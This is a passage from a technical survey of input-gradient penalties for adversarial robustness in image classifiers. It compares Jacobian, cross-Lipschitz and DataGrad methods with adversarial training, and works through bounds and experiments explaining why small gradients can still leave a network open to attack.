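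They also measured the Jacobian's average norm on MNIST, both at clean images and at images altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. In an undefended network, the averages were 0.14 and 0.188. With the penalty, they fell to 0.0315 and 0.055. The penalty is applied at the clean images, and the norm falls by a larger proportion there, but most of the reduction carries over to the perturbed images.

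The loss penalty requires one input gradient per image, while an exact Jacobian requires one for each logit. Computing the Jacobian therefore takes longer with more classes, from ten gradients per image on CIFAR-10 to a thousand on the usual ImageNet task.

### Penalising differences between classes

A classifier's decision depends only on the differences between its logits. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used this fact in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* to derive a penalty from a guarantee that holds against any attack.

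Suppose the network predicts class c, and let the gap to another class j be the difference between their logits. A perturbation must close this gap to change the prediction to j. Per unit of distance, the gap can shrink by no more than the dual norm of its gradient. If that norm stays below M everywhere within a distance R of the image, the perturbation must be at least as long as the smaller of gap/M and R. The guaranteed distance is the lowest such bound over all other classes, with R chosen to make it as large as possible. For linear classifiers, the result is exact.

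A bound on the slope over the whole input space also gives guarantees, but weaker ones. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that a good robust classifier should be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes, and these sharp changes determine the global bound. In their networks with one hidden layer, guarantees based on the global bound were on average 13% to 69% as large as those based on the local one, depending on the dataset and training method.

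Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is a cheaper stand-in for the quantity in the guarantee. For each training image, it averages the squared 2-norm of the difference between two logit gradients over all K² pairs of classes:

(1/K²) · Σ over l, m of ‖∇z_l − ∇z_m‖₂²

The penalty uses the slope at one point in place of the steepest slope in a region, so a small penalty does not by itself guarantee robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko compute the guarantee separately after training.

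Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the predictions nor this penalty, but it does change the Jacobian penalty. If we add five times the first pixel to both logits in the earlier example, the Frobenius norm of J rises from 2.83 to 8.83.

A little algebra shows exactly how the two penalties are related. Expanding the squares turns the cross-Lipschitz penalty into

(2/K) · Σ over l of ‖∇z_l − a‖₂²

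where a is the average of the K logit gradients. It is a squared Jacobian penalty with the part common to all classes removed. This also weakens an objection by Jakubovitz and Giryes, who argue that the cross-Lipschitz penalty is expensive because it needs K(K − 1)/2 norms. The rewritten form needs only the K gradients that their own method uses.

### Squared and unsquared penalties

The choice between a norm and its square corresponds to a choice of attacker. An attacker with a hard budget ε moves each image as far as the budget permits and raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the appropriate dual norm. Now suppose that the attacker has no fixed limit but pays a cost of γt² for moving an image a distance t. The net gain is ‖g‖t − γt², which is largest at t = ‖g‖/(2γ). Substituting this distance gives

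‖g‖² / (4γ)

A quadratic cost on the attacker's changes to an image produces a squared gradient penalty with λ = 1/(4γ). The attacker moves the image a distance of 2λ‖g‖, so it moves further when the loss is steeper.

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) treats both cases as part of a more general problem, in which the attacker can alter the whole training distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. Roughly, this distance measures how far the data have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the distance of order r, the attacker must in effect keep the r-th root of the average of t^r over all images at or below ε.

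Their main theorem for smooth losses shows that, as ε shrinks to zero, the worst average loss approaches

average loss + ε · (average of ‖g‖^s)^(1/s), where 1/r + 1/s = 1

Take two training images with gradient norms of 1 and 7, and set ε = 0.1:

| Order r | Distances the attacker moves the two images | Average rise in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinity | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.02 and 0.14 | 0.5 |
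| 1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.7 |

With infinite order, each image has its own budget, and the penalty is the one Lyu and colleagues derived, averaged over the training set. With order 1, the attacker uses the whole budget on the image with the largest gradient, so the penalty depends on that gradient. With order 2, the penalty is ε times the root mean square of the gradient norms.

Order 2 also links a hard limit on the attack's size to a quadratic penalty on distance. If the attacker's objective is penalised by γ = 25 times the squared distance, the two images move by 0.02 and 0.14, as in the middle row. The root-mean-square penalty and the squared penalty thus describe the same attack, with its size limited in the first case and penalised in the second. Jakubovitz and Giryes take the square root of the sum over the whole batch, which gives their penalty the same form as order 2, though they apply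 it to logits and do not derive it from an attacker.

The theorem requires a differentiable loss, which, read strictly, rules out ReLU networks. For r ≥ 2, if the gradient is Lipschitz, the approximation error is of order ε² times the Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate at a fixed budget such as 8/255 in a network with strong curvature.

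Gao and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with logistic loss, the worst average loss at order 1 is exactly the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of the weights. The penalty has no factor of 1 − P, so it does not vanish for confident predictions. This is because the attacker can leave nearly all the data alone and move a tiny fraction so far that the classifier becomes confidently wrong, where the loss increases at its full rate.

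Treating the penalties as one family shows what a given λ means. In an unsquared loss penalty, λ is the attacker's budget. In a squared penalty, the corresponding budget is 2λ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient norm, so it shrinks as training flattens the loss. With λ = 0.01, an image with a gradient norm of 7 is trained against a perturbation of length 0.14. If training reduces that norm to 0.7, the perturbation shrinks to 0.014. The same λ may therefore correspond to quite different budgets in two papers, even when both use the 2-norm of the gradient of the same loss.

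Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify double backpropagation with their unsquared 2-norm penalty, while Ross and Doshi-Velez square the norm. For one image, the two versions push the gradient in the same direction. Across a dataset, the squared version puts much more pressure on images with the largest gradients and almost none on those with gradients near zero.

### Members that fit only loosely

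Virtual adversarial training has no first-order term. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) searches for the input change, within a budget ε, that most alters the network's predicted probabilities. It penalises the size of that alteration, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Replacing the divergence with the loss on the correct label gives ordinary adversarial training. The method is "virtual" because it uses the network's own predictions in place of labels, so it can also use unlabelled images, as *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) notes.

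The divergence has its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) therefore expands it to second order as ½·rᵀHr, where r is the change to the image and H is the Hessian of the divergence at the clean image. If the 2-norm of r is at most ε, the penalty is approximately ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of H. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* counts the method as a special case of a general gradient penalty, but a penalty on the divergence's gradient at the clean image would always be zero.

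H is still connected to the loss gradient g, because it is the average of ggᵀ over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, the same kind of average as in the previous section. In the two-class example, the squared gradient norm averages 0.72, nine times the value that double backpropagation would penalise. Most of that average comes from the unlikely label, so confidence hides the sensitivity of the logits much less than it does in double backpropagation. Bishop's noise penalty has the same form in a two-class problem, but it sums the eigenvalues of H and so covers all directions, while virtual adversarial training penalises only the worst one.

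The layerwise penalty in Gu and Rigazio's *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) also fits the family only loosely. They first tried to clean adversarial digits with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, before passing them to the classifier. This removed most of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, they could cause errors with smaller changes than the classifier alone had required. For a convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They concluded that robustness had to be part of training the whole network.

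They borrowed their penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which keeps the Jacobian of its hidden layer small. (They describe that penalty as a squared norm, but their formulas show the norm without the square.) Ideally, they would have penalised the Jacobian of the final output with respect to the input. They considered this too expensive and instead added up a separate penalty for each layer:

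L(x) + Σ over layers j of λ_j · ‖∂h_j/∂h_(j−1)‖_F

where h_j is the output of layer j and h_0 is the image. The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layer Jacobians, and its norm is at most the product of theirs. Making every layer less sensitive thus lowers a ceiling on the sensitivity of the network. The ceiling can be far too high, however. Suppose one layer multiplies the first pixel by 10 and discards the second, and the next layer discards the first value and multiplies the second by 10. Each layer's Jacobian has a norm of 10, which puts the ceiling at 100, but the output of the two layers together does not depend on the image at all.

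## Is penalising the gradient the same as training on adversarial examples?

When the attack budget is small, penalising the gradient is nearly the same as training on adversarial examples. An attack with budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g, so training on attacked images also penalises large gradients. One way of computing the weight update for a gradient penalty is also a form of adversarial training.

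### Double backpropagation

To train with a penalty on g, a program has to work out how g would change if each weight changed. Double backpropagation does this in four steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network, store the input to every activation function, and compute the loss and the error vector e (the predicted probabilities minus the label).
2. Work backwards from e to the pixels. At each layer, multiply by the slopes of the activation functions and then by the transposed weights. The vector that reaches the pixels is g.
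3. Compute the penalty, for example λ‖g‖₂², and add it to the loss.
4. Treat the first three steps as one long calculation and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives step 2 as a short recursion and notes that step 4 is more involved. Each weight matrix appears twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. The error vector and the activation slopes also depend on the weights. ReLU units make this easier because their slopes are 0 or 1 and almost never change when a weight changes slightly.

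The different effects appear even in a model with one pixel and one weight. Let the log-odds of the correct label be wx, with x = 1 and w = 2, so the correct label has probability P = 0.88. The size of the input gradient is (1 − P)w, or 0.238. Raising w increases this directly at a rate of 0.119, but it also makes the model more confident, which reduces the gradient at a rate of 0.210. The total derivative is −0.091, so the penalty pushes the weight up, while the decision boundary stays at x = 0.

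The error vector also determines whether the penalty affects the biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's score gives the biases no update. A penalty on the loss gradient updates them because they affect e. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by adding a constant to the correct logit, as in the previous section's example.

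### DataGrad

Gu and Rigazio, and others who wanted a gradient penalty in 2014 and 2015, had trouble with step 4. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles proposed a shortcut called DataGrad in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*.

The difficulty is that g has a derivative for every pair of a pixel and a weight. A network with a million weights and 784 pixels has 784 million of them. But the update only needs this huge matrix multiplied by one vector y, the derivative of the penalty with respect to g. For a 1-norm penalty, y is sign(g). For a squared 2-norm penalty, it is 2g. The product is the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the image moves in the direction y, and a program can estimate this rate by moving the image a little:

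1. Backpropagate on the clean image to get both the weight gradient and g.
2. Compute y from g.
3. Form the perturbed image x + φy, where φ is a small step.
4. Backpropagate on the perturbed image to get a second weight gradient.
5. Subtract the clean weight gradient from the second one and divide by φ.

This takes two forward and two backward passes, all of them ordinary. In the one-pixel model, sign(g) is −1, so the perturbation lowers the pixel. The estimates are as follows:

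| Step φ | Derivative of the penalty with respect to the weight |
| --- | --- |
| Exact value | −0.091 |
| 0.01 | −0.090 |
| 0.1 | −0.085 |
| 0.5 | −0.031 |
| 1 | +0.119 |

The estimate is accurate to within about 7% for a step of 0.1. A step of 1 takes the pixel to the decision boundary, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

Another finite-difference method works with the loss instead of the weight gradient. It computes the unit vector d = g/‖g‖₂, treats d as a constant, and penalises s², where

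s = (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h

is the average slope of the loss over a short distance h. Differentiating s² gives the same difference of weight gradients as in DataGrad, multiplied by 2s/h, so images with steeper losses get larger updates. Because the method measures the slope over a distance, it also penalises some of the upward curvature that the gradient at the image misses.

### How the penalty becomes adversarial training

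Adding DataGrad's estimate to the ordinary weight gradient gives the complete update:

(1 − λ/φ) · (weight gradient at x) + (λ/φ) · (weight gradient at x + φy)

With a 1-norm penalty, x + φy is the FGSM image with ε = φ. If λ = 0.05 and φ = 0.1, each update is half an update on the clean image and half an update on the FGSM image, the same mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached the same result from the other direction. They started from the average of the clean loss and the loss after an attack with budget ε. The attack adds about ε‖g‖ to the loss, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm, so the average is

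L + (ε/2)‖g‖

For ε = 0.1, the penalty weight is again 0.05. In general, if adversarial images make up a fraction a of the training loss, the matching penalty weight is aε.

Training only on adversarial images corresponds to λ = ε, which is the weight in Lyu and colleagues' derivation and the way they trained. Ororbia and colleagues argued that this procedure optimises a DataGrad objective in which the clean term happens to cancel. They are right about the form of the update, but it amounts to a gradient penalty only if the step is small. On MNIST, Lyu and colleagues used a 2-norm budget of 1, nearly four times the average perturbation length that was enough to fool their softmax classifier.

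Ororbia and colleagues' experiments with DataGrad partly test the equivalence, although that was not their purpose. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 784 ReLU units on MNIST, the only dataset they used, and varied λ and φ separately. Some networks also had to detect whether a digit had been rotated. The table shows accuracy on FGSM images with ε = 0.1, which they computed on an undefended network and transferred to the others. The undefended network scored 10.8% on these images.

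| Network | λ | φ | Weight on clean images | Weight on FGSM images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 55.2% |
| Digits only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 85.8% |
| Digits only | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 94.3% |
| Digits and rotation | 0.1 | 0.01 | −9 | 10 | 93.8% |
| Digits and rotation | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 | 2 | 96.7% |
| Digits and rotation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 97.5% |

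(The weights follow from the update formula. A negative weight means that the update pushes the clean loss up, which the much larger push on the nearby FGSM image offsets.)

At λ = 0.01, training on larger perturbations helped greatly, even though the adversarial images made up only a tenth of the loss. The finite difference therefore can't be a good approximation to the penalty at all these steps, because accuracy would then depend on λ and hardly at all on φ. The larger perturbations may have helped so much because a network soon fits the clean digits almost perfectly, after which the adversarial images supply most of the remaining gradient.

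At λ = 0.1 the step matters much less. The version with φ = 0.01 is the closest to a true gradient penalty, and it protected the network well. The version with φ = 0.1, which is plain adversarial training on the digit task, made less than half as many errors (2.5% against 6.2%) and produced the best network in the comparison. Ororbia and colleagues report one figure per setting, so small differences mean little.

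They also attacked networks directly with FGSM. At ε = 0.1, the best digits-only network kept 83.7% accuracy, compared with 10.8% for the undefended network and 30.1% for one with a 1-norm penalty on its weights. They did not try an iterative attack such as PGD.

The squared 2-norm version of DataGrad reached only 17.6% accuracy on the transferred images at λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, probably because its perturbation is 2φ times the gradient and so shrinks with it. For an image with a gradient norm of 0.28, the perturbation has a length of 0.056, while an FGSM perturbation of 0.1 on 784 pixels has a length of 2.8. Ororbia and colleagues used the same kind of perturbation as an attack, and accuracy never fell below 92%. Because the attack barely changed images with small gradients, this result doesn't support their conclusion that 2-norm adversarial examples are much less of a concern.

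### Holding the perturbation fixed

The perturbation depends on the weights, because the attack computes it from g. Adversarial training normally ignores this and treats the perturbed image as fixed data. The full derivative of the attacked loss has two parts:

(weight gradient at x + δ, with δ fixed) + (input gradient at x + δ) · (change in δ per change in the weights)

Ororbia and colleagues say that Goodfellow and colleagues left out the second part because it is hard to compute. For FGSM, however, it is almost always zero, because the perturbation uses only the signs of g, and a small change in the weights doesn't change any of them unless an entry of g is passing through zero. When a sign does flip, that pixel jumps by 2ε and the loss can jump too, which the derivative doesn't capture. The jump in the loss shrinks like ε², faster than the penalty, so it becomes negligible by comparison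 as ε goes to zero.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested a version of FGSM training that also backpropagated through the perturbation. It took longer and made no significant difference, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the extra backpropagation adds nothing to the gradient.

For a 2-norm attack, the perturbation εg/‖g‖₂ has a fixed length, so only its direction can change. A small change in direction has no first-order effect on the loss if the gradient at the perturbed image still points along g, so the omitted part is zero unless the gradient's direction differs between the two images. The omitted part again grows like ε², while the penalty grows like ε, so holding the perturbation fixed becomes exact as ε approaches zero and less accurate as ε increases.

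For attacks that find the true worst case, however, the omitted part is zero, a result known as Danskin's theorem. The omitted part is the product of the loss's gradient with respect to the perturbation and the perturbation's response to a change in the weights. At an exact maximum, the loss rises only in directions that leave the allowed region, while a small change in the weights moves the perturbation along the edge, so the product is zero. PGD training can therefore hold the perturbation fixed at any budget, as long as PGD really finds the maximum. Ororbia and colleagues argue that the omitted part is generally nonzero for these attacks too, because the worst perturbation lies on the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising, but they overlook which way the perturbation can move.

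The squared penalty in DataGrad is a special case because the direction, y = 2g, has to stay fixed. Differentiating through y as well would double the update.

The equivalence therefore depends mainly on the gradient hardly changing within the budget. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a standard bound: if the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the first-order estimate of the loss under a 2-norm attack is off by at most βε²/2. It also extends the previous section's result for a quadratic cost to other cost functions, each of which produces its own gradient penalty.

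For a linear classifier, the input gradient of the score is the same at every input. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds showing that adversarial training of such a classifier acts essentially as a dual-norm penalty on the weights.

### A direct comparison on CIFAR-10

Lyu and colleagues never compared the penalty with adversarial training experimentally. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10, using networks with six convolutional layers of 64 channels each and a final linear layer. They trained a separate network for each combination of method and strength. The methods included:

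- penalties on the 1-norm and the 2-norm of g
- training on a mixture of clean images and one-step attacks, in the infinity-norm and the 2-norm
- training with seven-step PGD
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

They then attacked every network with PGD and measured its vulnerability, meaning the share of images whose predicted label changed. (This counts a change from one wrong label to another, so it is slightly different from the loss of accuracy.)

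In plots of gradient norm, vulnerability and clean accuracy against ε, the curve for each penalty nearly coincided with the curve for training on its matching attack. This is the most direct evidence for the equivalence, because we would not otherwise expect a penalty weight and an attack budget to have matching effects. PGD training gave very similar curves, even though it builds each attack in several steps. All these methods offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, but the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse at higher strengths.

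The average gradient norm also predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of training method. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the measurement with FGSM, one-step and iterative 2-norm attacks, and DeepFool. Some attacks fooled many more images than others, but for each attack, vulnerability rose almost in proportion to the gradient norm.

To their surprise, the choice of norm made almost no difference once they had rescaled the budgets for the number of pixels. They found that the average 1-norm and 2-norm of g were almost exactly proportional across all the networks, and suggest that this would happen if the entries of g behaved like uncorrelated random numbers with the same spread. If those entries were also normally distributed, the 1-norm for a CIFAR-10 image would be about 44 times the 2-norm, and shrinking one would shrink the other. The gradient in these networks was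 therefore not concentrated on a few pixels, and Lyu and colleagues' concern about the 1-norm had little practical importance.

These results apply to very small attacks, with a PGD budget of 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), roughly a sixth of the customary 8/255. By the bound above, the relative error of the first-order estimate can grow in proportion to the budget. For example, if the gradient has a norm of 1 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the estimated rise in the loss at a budget of 0.02 is 0.02, with an error of at most 10%. At six times that budget, the error can reach 60%. These limits double if training halves the gradient but leaves the curvature unchanged, so a penalty that succeeds in shrinking the gradient can make the first-order estimate less accurate. At larger budgets, even one-step adversarial training can fail against PGD, so a penalty that matched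 a one-step attack would not necessarily defend against PGD.

### Larger images and new images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also extended the first section's √d rule for a weighted sum to deep networks. They proved that in a ReLU network with standard random starting weights, the expected squared 2-norm of each logit's gradient is the same for any number of pixels d and any architecture in a broad class.

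The proof computes the expected squared gradient at a pixel by adding up the contributions of all paths from that pixel to the output. A standard starting weight has a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and a ReLU blocks about half the paths that reach it, so each path contributes the product of 1/(number of inputs) over the units it passes through. This product is also the probability of following that path on a random walk backwards from the output. The walk must end at some pixel, so the contributions of all d pixels add up to 1, an average of 1/d each. A typical gradient entry therefore has size 1/√d, and the 1-norm, which sums the sizes of all d entries, grows like √d.

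The proof covers only untrained networks, so the paper also tests the prediction on trained ones. The experiments used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, with a network of the same number of weights trained at each size. The copies add no information, and a network could average them. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the 1-norm of the gradient still grew with the square root of the number of pixels, about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, and vulnerability grew with it.

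PGD training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it. In effect, the network had learned to treat the copies as one pixel. Clean accuracy began to fall at about the strength that removed the growth. On real 256 by 256 pixel photographs from a 12-class subset of ImageNet, PGD training gave a better trade-off than shrinking the images first, so it does more than undo the enlargement.

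Architecture can help too. The theory predicts smaller gradients when a network reduces image size by averaging neighbouring values (average pooling) instead of skipping positions. Networks with average pooling were more robust at nearly the same accuracy, but robustness improved less than predicted because their gradients grew about tenfold during training.

Small gradients on the training images did not carry over to new images, which is a more serious problem for gradient penalties. After about 50 passes through the enlarged dataset, the gradient norm on the training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size, even without regularisation. On the test images, the gradient norm kept rising and still grew like √d. Part of this gap probably comes from the error vector, which is close to zero on training images the network has fitted but can be large on a test image it gets wrong.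 A penalty acts only on the training images, where the gradient may already be small.

Vulnerability rose along with the cross-entropy loss on the test images, even while test accuracy was still improving. Stopping training when this loss was lowest produced a more robust but slightly less accurate network.

The same experiments show that the first-order estimate can be far off even for tiny attacks. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. On the largest images, the gradient at the original image was on average half as large as the gradients around it, so attacks raised the loss about twice as much as estimated. The gradient norm still ranked the networks reliably. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the difference between the gradient at an image and those around it might explain why training with iterative attacks works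 better in practice than training with one-step attacks.

### Training without input gradients

Every method so far differentiates the loss or the logits with respect to the pixels. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, propose to avoid this by replacing the search for the worst perturbation with a penalty that needs only extra forward calculations before the usual backward pass for the weights.

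Their penalty measures what the ReLU units do to the output. If the inputs to a layer's units are (3, −2), the units return (3, 0), so they have added a correction of (0, 2). The method carries this correction through the weights of all later layers but skips their activation functions. The result is one number per class. It then adds a random multiple of these numbers, between −1 and 1, to the logits and penalises the network if its prediction changes. It repeats this for every layer with ReLU units. ("Householder" refers to a standard type of reflection, which Johnson and Rim use to write each ReLU layer as a simple matrix.)

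Carrying the same corrections backwards to the pixels gives a few directions in which the network should be especially sensitive. For their MNIST network, there are seven. To test this, they removed the part lying in those seven directions from perturbations that AutoAttack had found. The success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, whereas removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. The directions clearly matter to the attack, although training uses only the effects on the output.

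The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The budget is a fraction of each image's 2-norm, which averages about 9.2, so a budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation of length about 0.92 on average.

| Relative budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
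| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at budgets up to 0.02, but at those budgets the undefended network is also within 0.4 percentage points of the best result, so larger budgets are more informative. At larger budgets, the penalty provides real protection, but less than three-step PGD training, which takes about as long (13.4 seconds per pass through the data, against 12.7). Training with 40 steps takes 8.7 times as long as the penalty. The penalty falls further behind against infinity-norm attacks, with 70.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 88.7% for 40-step training.

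Unlike DataGrad, this method is not a form of adversarial training. It never perturbs an image, and it does not use the correct label, so it cannot identify which changes would raise the loss. It also controls only the part of the network's response that comes from the ReLU corrections. If all of a network's units were active, there would be no corrections to penalise, however steeply the logits changed with the pixels. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST and do not claim it would work on larger images.

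## Why can a network with small gradients still be fooled?

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at each training image, but that slope can be close to zero even when there is an adversarial example well within the attacker's perturbation limit. The network may be so confident that its loss has flattened out, which is called saturation. All the outputs may have shrunk together, which reduces both the gradient and the correct class's lead over the other classes. Or the loss may be flat at the image itself but steep right beside it.

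### Saturation and small margins

The previous section's one-pixel model shows the effects of both confidence and shrinking outputs. Its weight is k, so the log-odds of the correct label are kx, and the image stays at x = 1. The decision boundary is at x = 0 for every positive k, and the size of the loss gradient at the image is k/(1 + e^k).

| k | Probability of the correct label | Size of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary |
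| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.0050 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 1 |

Raising k from 1 to 10 makes the gradient about 600 times smaller but doesn't move the boundary. The first-order estimate of an attack's effect is then far too low. An attack of size 1.1 moves the pixel to −0.1, just past the boundary. With k = 10, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.0005 and the actual rise is 1.31. With k = 1, the estimate is 0.30 and the actual rise is 0.43, so the attack raises the loss more in the model with the smaller gradient.

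Lowering k to 0.01 also shrinks the gradient, about 54-fold. The loss now rises very slowly towards the boundary, but a very small rise is enough to flip the prediction. Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, point out that shrinking the gradient does nothing for robustness if the gap between the current loss and the loss at which the prediction flips closes at the same time.

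The gradient in this model is largest near k = 1.28, and a penalty pushes k away from that value, whether k is above or below it. Since the ordinary loss is lower when k is large, the model is more likely to saturate unless λ is very large.

FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does not by itself stop it. FGSM fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. At k = 20, the probability of the correct label rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A program that computes the error as 1 minus that probability gets a gradient of zero, so FGSM returns the original image.

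### A steep loss beside a flat point

A single ReLU unit can hide a steep slope. Suppose that raising one pixel by t changes the log-odds of the correct label to

3 − 200 · max(0, t − 0.01)

At the image itself, where t = 0, the model gives the correct label a probability of 95%. The gradient there is exactly zero, so the gradient penalty is also zero and FGSM does not change the image. The unit switches on at t = 0.01, and the prediction flips at t = 0.025, within the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). PGD does better because it starts from a random point, and about a third of the possible starting points lie beyond t = 0.01, where the gradient is not zero.

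*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. A one-step attack reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on this network, compared with 19% on an ordinary network of the same design. The adversarially trained network had a larger average gradient than the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so a flatter loss cannot explain the result. The loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient pointed in a direction that was unhelpful to the attack.

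Attacks that did not use this gradient caused more errors. With perturbations limited to 16/256, one-step perturbations computed on the network itself caused errors on 26.6% of test images, compared with 36.3% for perturbations computed on an undefended network of another design. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to one-step training, in which the network's weights determine both the prediction and the attack. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM images either by making the network robust or by bending the loss around the training images so that FGSM produces weak perturbations. The second happened here, since FGSM perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks.

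An exact gradient penalty has the same blind spot, because it too uses only the gradient at the clean image.

### A bound that combines the three conditions

Finlay and Oberman derive a condition under which an image is safe from every perturbation smaller than ε. The condition requires a loss ℓ and a threshold ℓ₀ such that the classifier is right whenever ℓ is below ℓ₀. For ℓ, they mainly use the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, with a threshold of 0. For cross-entropy, the threshold could be ln 2, because a loss below ln 2 means the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier predicts it.

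The derivation has four steps, in which g is the input gradient of ℓ and ‖g‖\* its dual norm:

1. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size ε. Then ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ω(ε).
2. By Hölder's inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖\* · ‖δ‖.
3. To change the prediction, a perturbation has to raise the loss to at least ℓ₀. It therefore needs ‖g‖\* · ‖δ‖ + ω(ε) to be at least as large as the gap, ℓ₀ − ℓ(x).
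4. No perturbation smaller than ε can do this if

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖\* ≥ ε

Suppose the gap is 2, the gradient's dual norm is 20 and the budget is 0.05. If the linearisation error ω is 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.5/20 = 0.075. This exceeds 0.05, so the image is safe. The guarantee holds up to 0.05, not 0.075, because a larger budget would have a larger ω. If ω is 1.5, the left-hand side is only 0.025, so the image may still be safe but the bound doesn't prove it.

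Halving the gradient norm to 10 would be just enough to rescue the second case, since 0.5/10 = 0.05. But if the linearisation error reached 2, the numerator would be zero and no reduction in the gradient would help. Nor would it help in the ReLU example above, where the gradient is already zero but the linearisation error at a budget of 8/255 is at least 4.3, which exceeds the gap of 3.

How saturation affects the bound depends on the loss. In the one-pixel model, using the difference between the two logits gives a gap of k, a gradient of k and no linearisation error, so the bound is exactly 1 for every k. With cross-entropy and k = 10, dividing the gap of 0.69 by the gradient of 0.00045 would give a safe distance of about 1,500, and the linearisation error term has to correct the entire overestimate. Measuring the loss on logits therefore removes saturation, but not any curvature in the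 logits themselves.

### Why the bound is only a heuristic

Certifying an image requires the true value of ω(ε), which is a maximum over every possible input and every perturbation within the budget. Finlay and Oberman can only estimate it, by recording the largest linearisation error in each of many batches of images, fitting an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and taking a value far out in its tail. This sampling can easily miss a narrow region where the loss climbs steeply, which is the kind of region an attacker looks for.

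The estimate of ω failed on some images. For a CIFAR-10 network with a squared 1-norm penalty, the bound implied an error rate of at most 19.4% at a budget of 2/255, but attacks produced 24.9%. The true ω would have given a bound that attacks could not exceed.

Finlay and Oberman also give a simpler bound, which replaces the local gradient and ω with L, the largest gradient norm at any input. The smallest successful perturbation is then at least (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/L. In their infinity-norm tests this bound was vacuous, because it allowed an error rate of 100% at every budget they tried. Their measurements of gradients in the 2-norm suggest why:

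| CIFAR-10 network | Average gradient norm | Largest gradient norm | Linearisation error at a budget of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 3.05 | 122.34 | 1.80 |
| Squared 2-norm penalty, double backpropagation, λ = 1 | 2.75 | 56.09 | 1.31 |
| Squared 2-norm penalty, finite differences, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

The simpler bound applies the steepest gradient to every image, and in the undefended network that gradient is 40 times the average. The bound is even weaker in the infinity-norm, because the gradient is then measured in the dual norm, the 1-norm, which can be up to about 55 times the 2-norm for a CIFAR-10 gradient. Finlay and Oberman's outputs are probabilities, so the gap is at most 1, and even a budget of 2/255 would require L to be below 128 in the 1-norm. In the 2-norm, the simpler bound was loose but usable. For the network in the last row, it gave an average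 distance of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the bound with ω and 0.81 for the nearest adversarial examples that attacks found.

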